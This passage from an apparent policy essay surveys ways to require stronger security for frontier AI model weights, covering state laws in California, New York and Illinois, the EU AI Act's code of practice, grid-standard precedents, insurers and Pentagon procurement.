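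**State laws.** California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. Each company decides how strong that security should be, then has to follow its own plan. New York has adopted a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own practices and giving public bodies the means to check them.

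That evidence has an important gap. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a spy who quietly copied a model would normally cause neither. If California required developers to report every confirmed theft, it could create the public record that federal lawmakers have lacked, at very little cost to companies whose weights had not been stolen.

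Illinois seems to go further, because its law requires safeguards for weights and not only a published plan. Nee calls Illinois one of the first states to impose such obligations. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, an official or judge may have to decide whether a developer's defenses were good enough. That is hard to do without deciding which attackers those defenses should have stopped, and RAND's levels are the obvious reference. But the Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, so Congress could end the Illinois requirement before anyone learns much from it.

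American developers already have something close to an attacker-calibrated duty in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Under the accompanying code of practice, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it plans to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups (roughly OC3 attackers). A March 2025 draft called for at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final code, published that July, leaves out the level.

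OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. In August 2026, the Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

This could make a federal rule at SL3 easier to accept, because most of the companies would already have a similar duty. It could also make the rule harder to accept if the White House treated a European investigation of an American developer as an attack on American industry. The second outcome seems more likely in the short term, given how the administration talks about regulation.

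**Standards under the Accord.** NERC's voluntary standards for the electric grid eventually became law, which is an encouraging precedent. An agency that wanted a rule could write one much more easily if the six companies had already agreed on a standard. But NERC's members had a direct stake in each other's reliability, because a badly run power company could black out its neighbors. A theft from OpenAI would hurt Google much less directly, and might even help it if customers switched. It also took electricity companies 40 years and several blackouts to get from voluntary standards to a law.

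**Insurers and large customers.** An insurer can require better security as a condition of coverage, without any legislation. Card companies similarly use contracts to require merchants to protect payment data. For model weights, insurers would have little past experience to base prices on. They would also have limited reason to care about harm to the public unless courts made the developer pay for it.

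Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer might therefore push a developer toward SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs, but it would have little reason to ask for SL4, where the main concern is state attackers, if its policy excluded theft by an intelligence service.

The Pentagon could require graded security from its AI suppliers through procurement contracts, without a new law. This is in principle the shortest route to a change, although a company can still refuse the contract. The Pentagon would normally publish a proposed contract clause for comment, so outsiders could for the first time compare a draft with the companies' objections to it.
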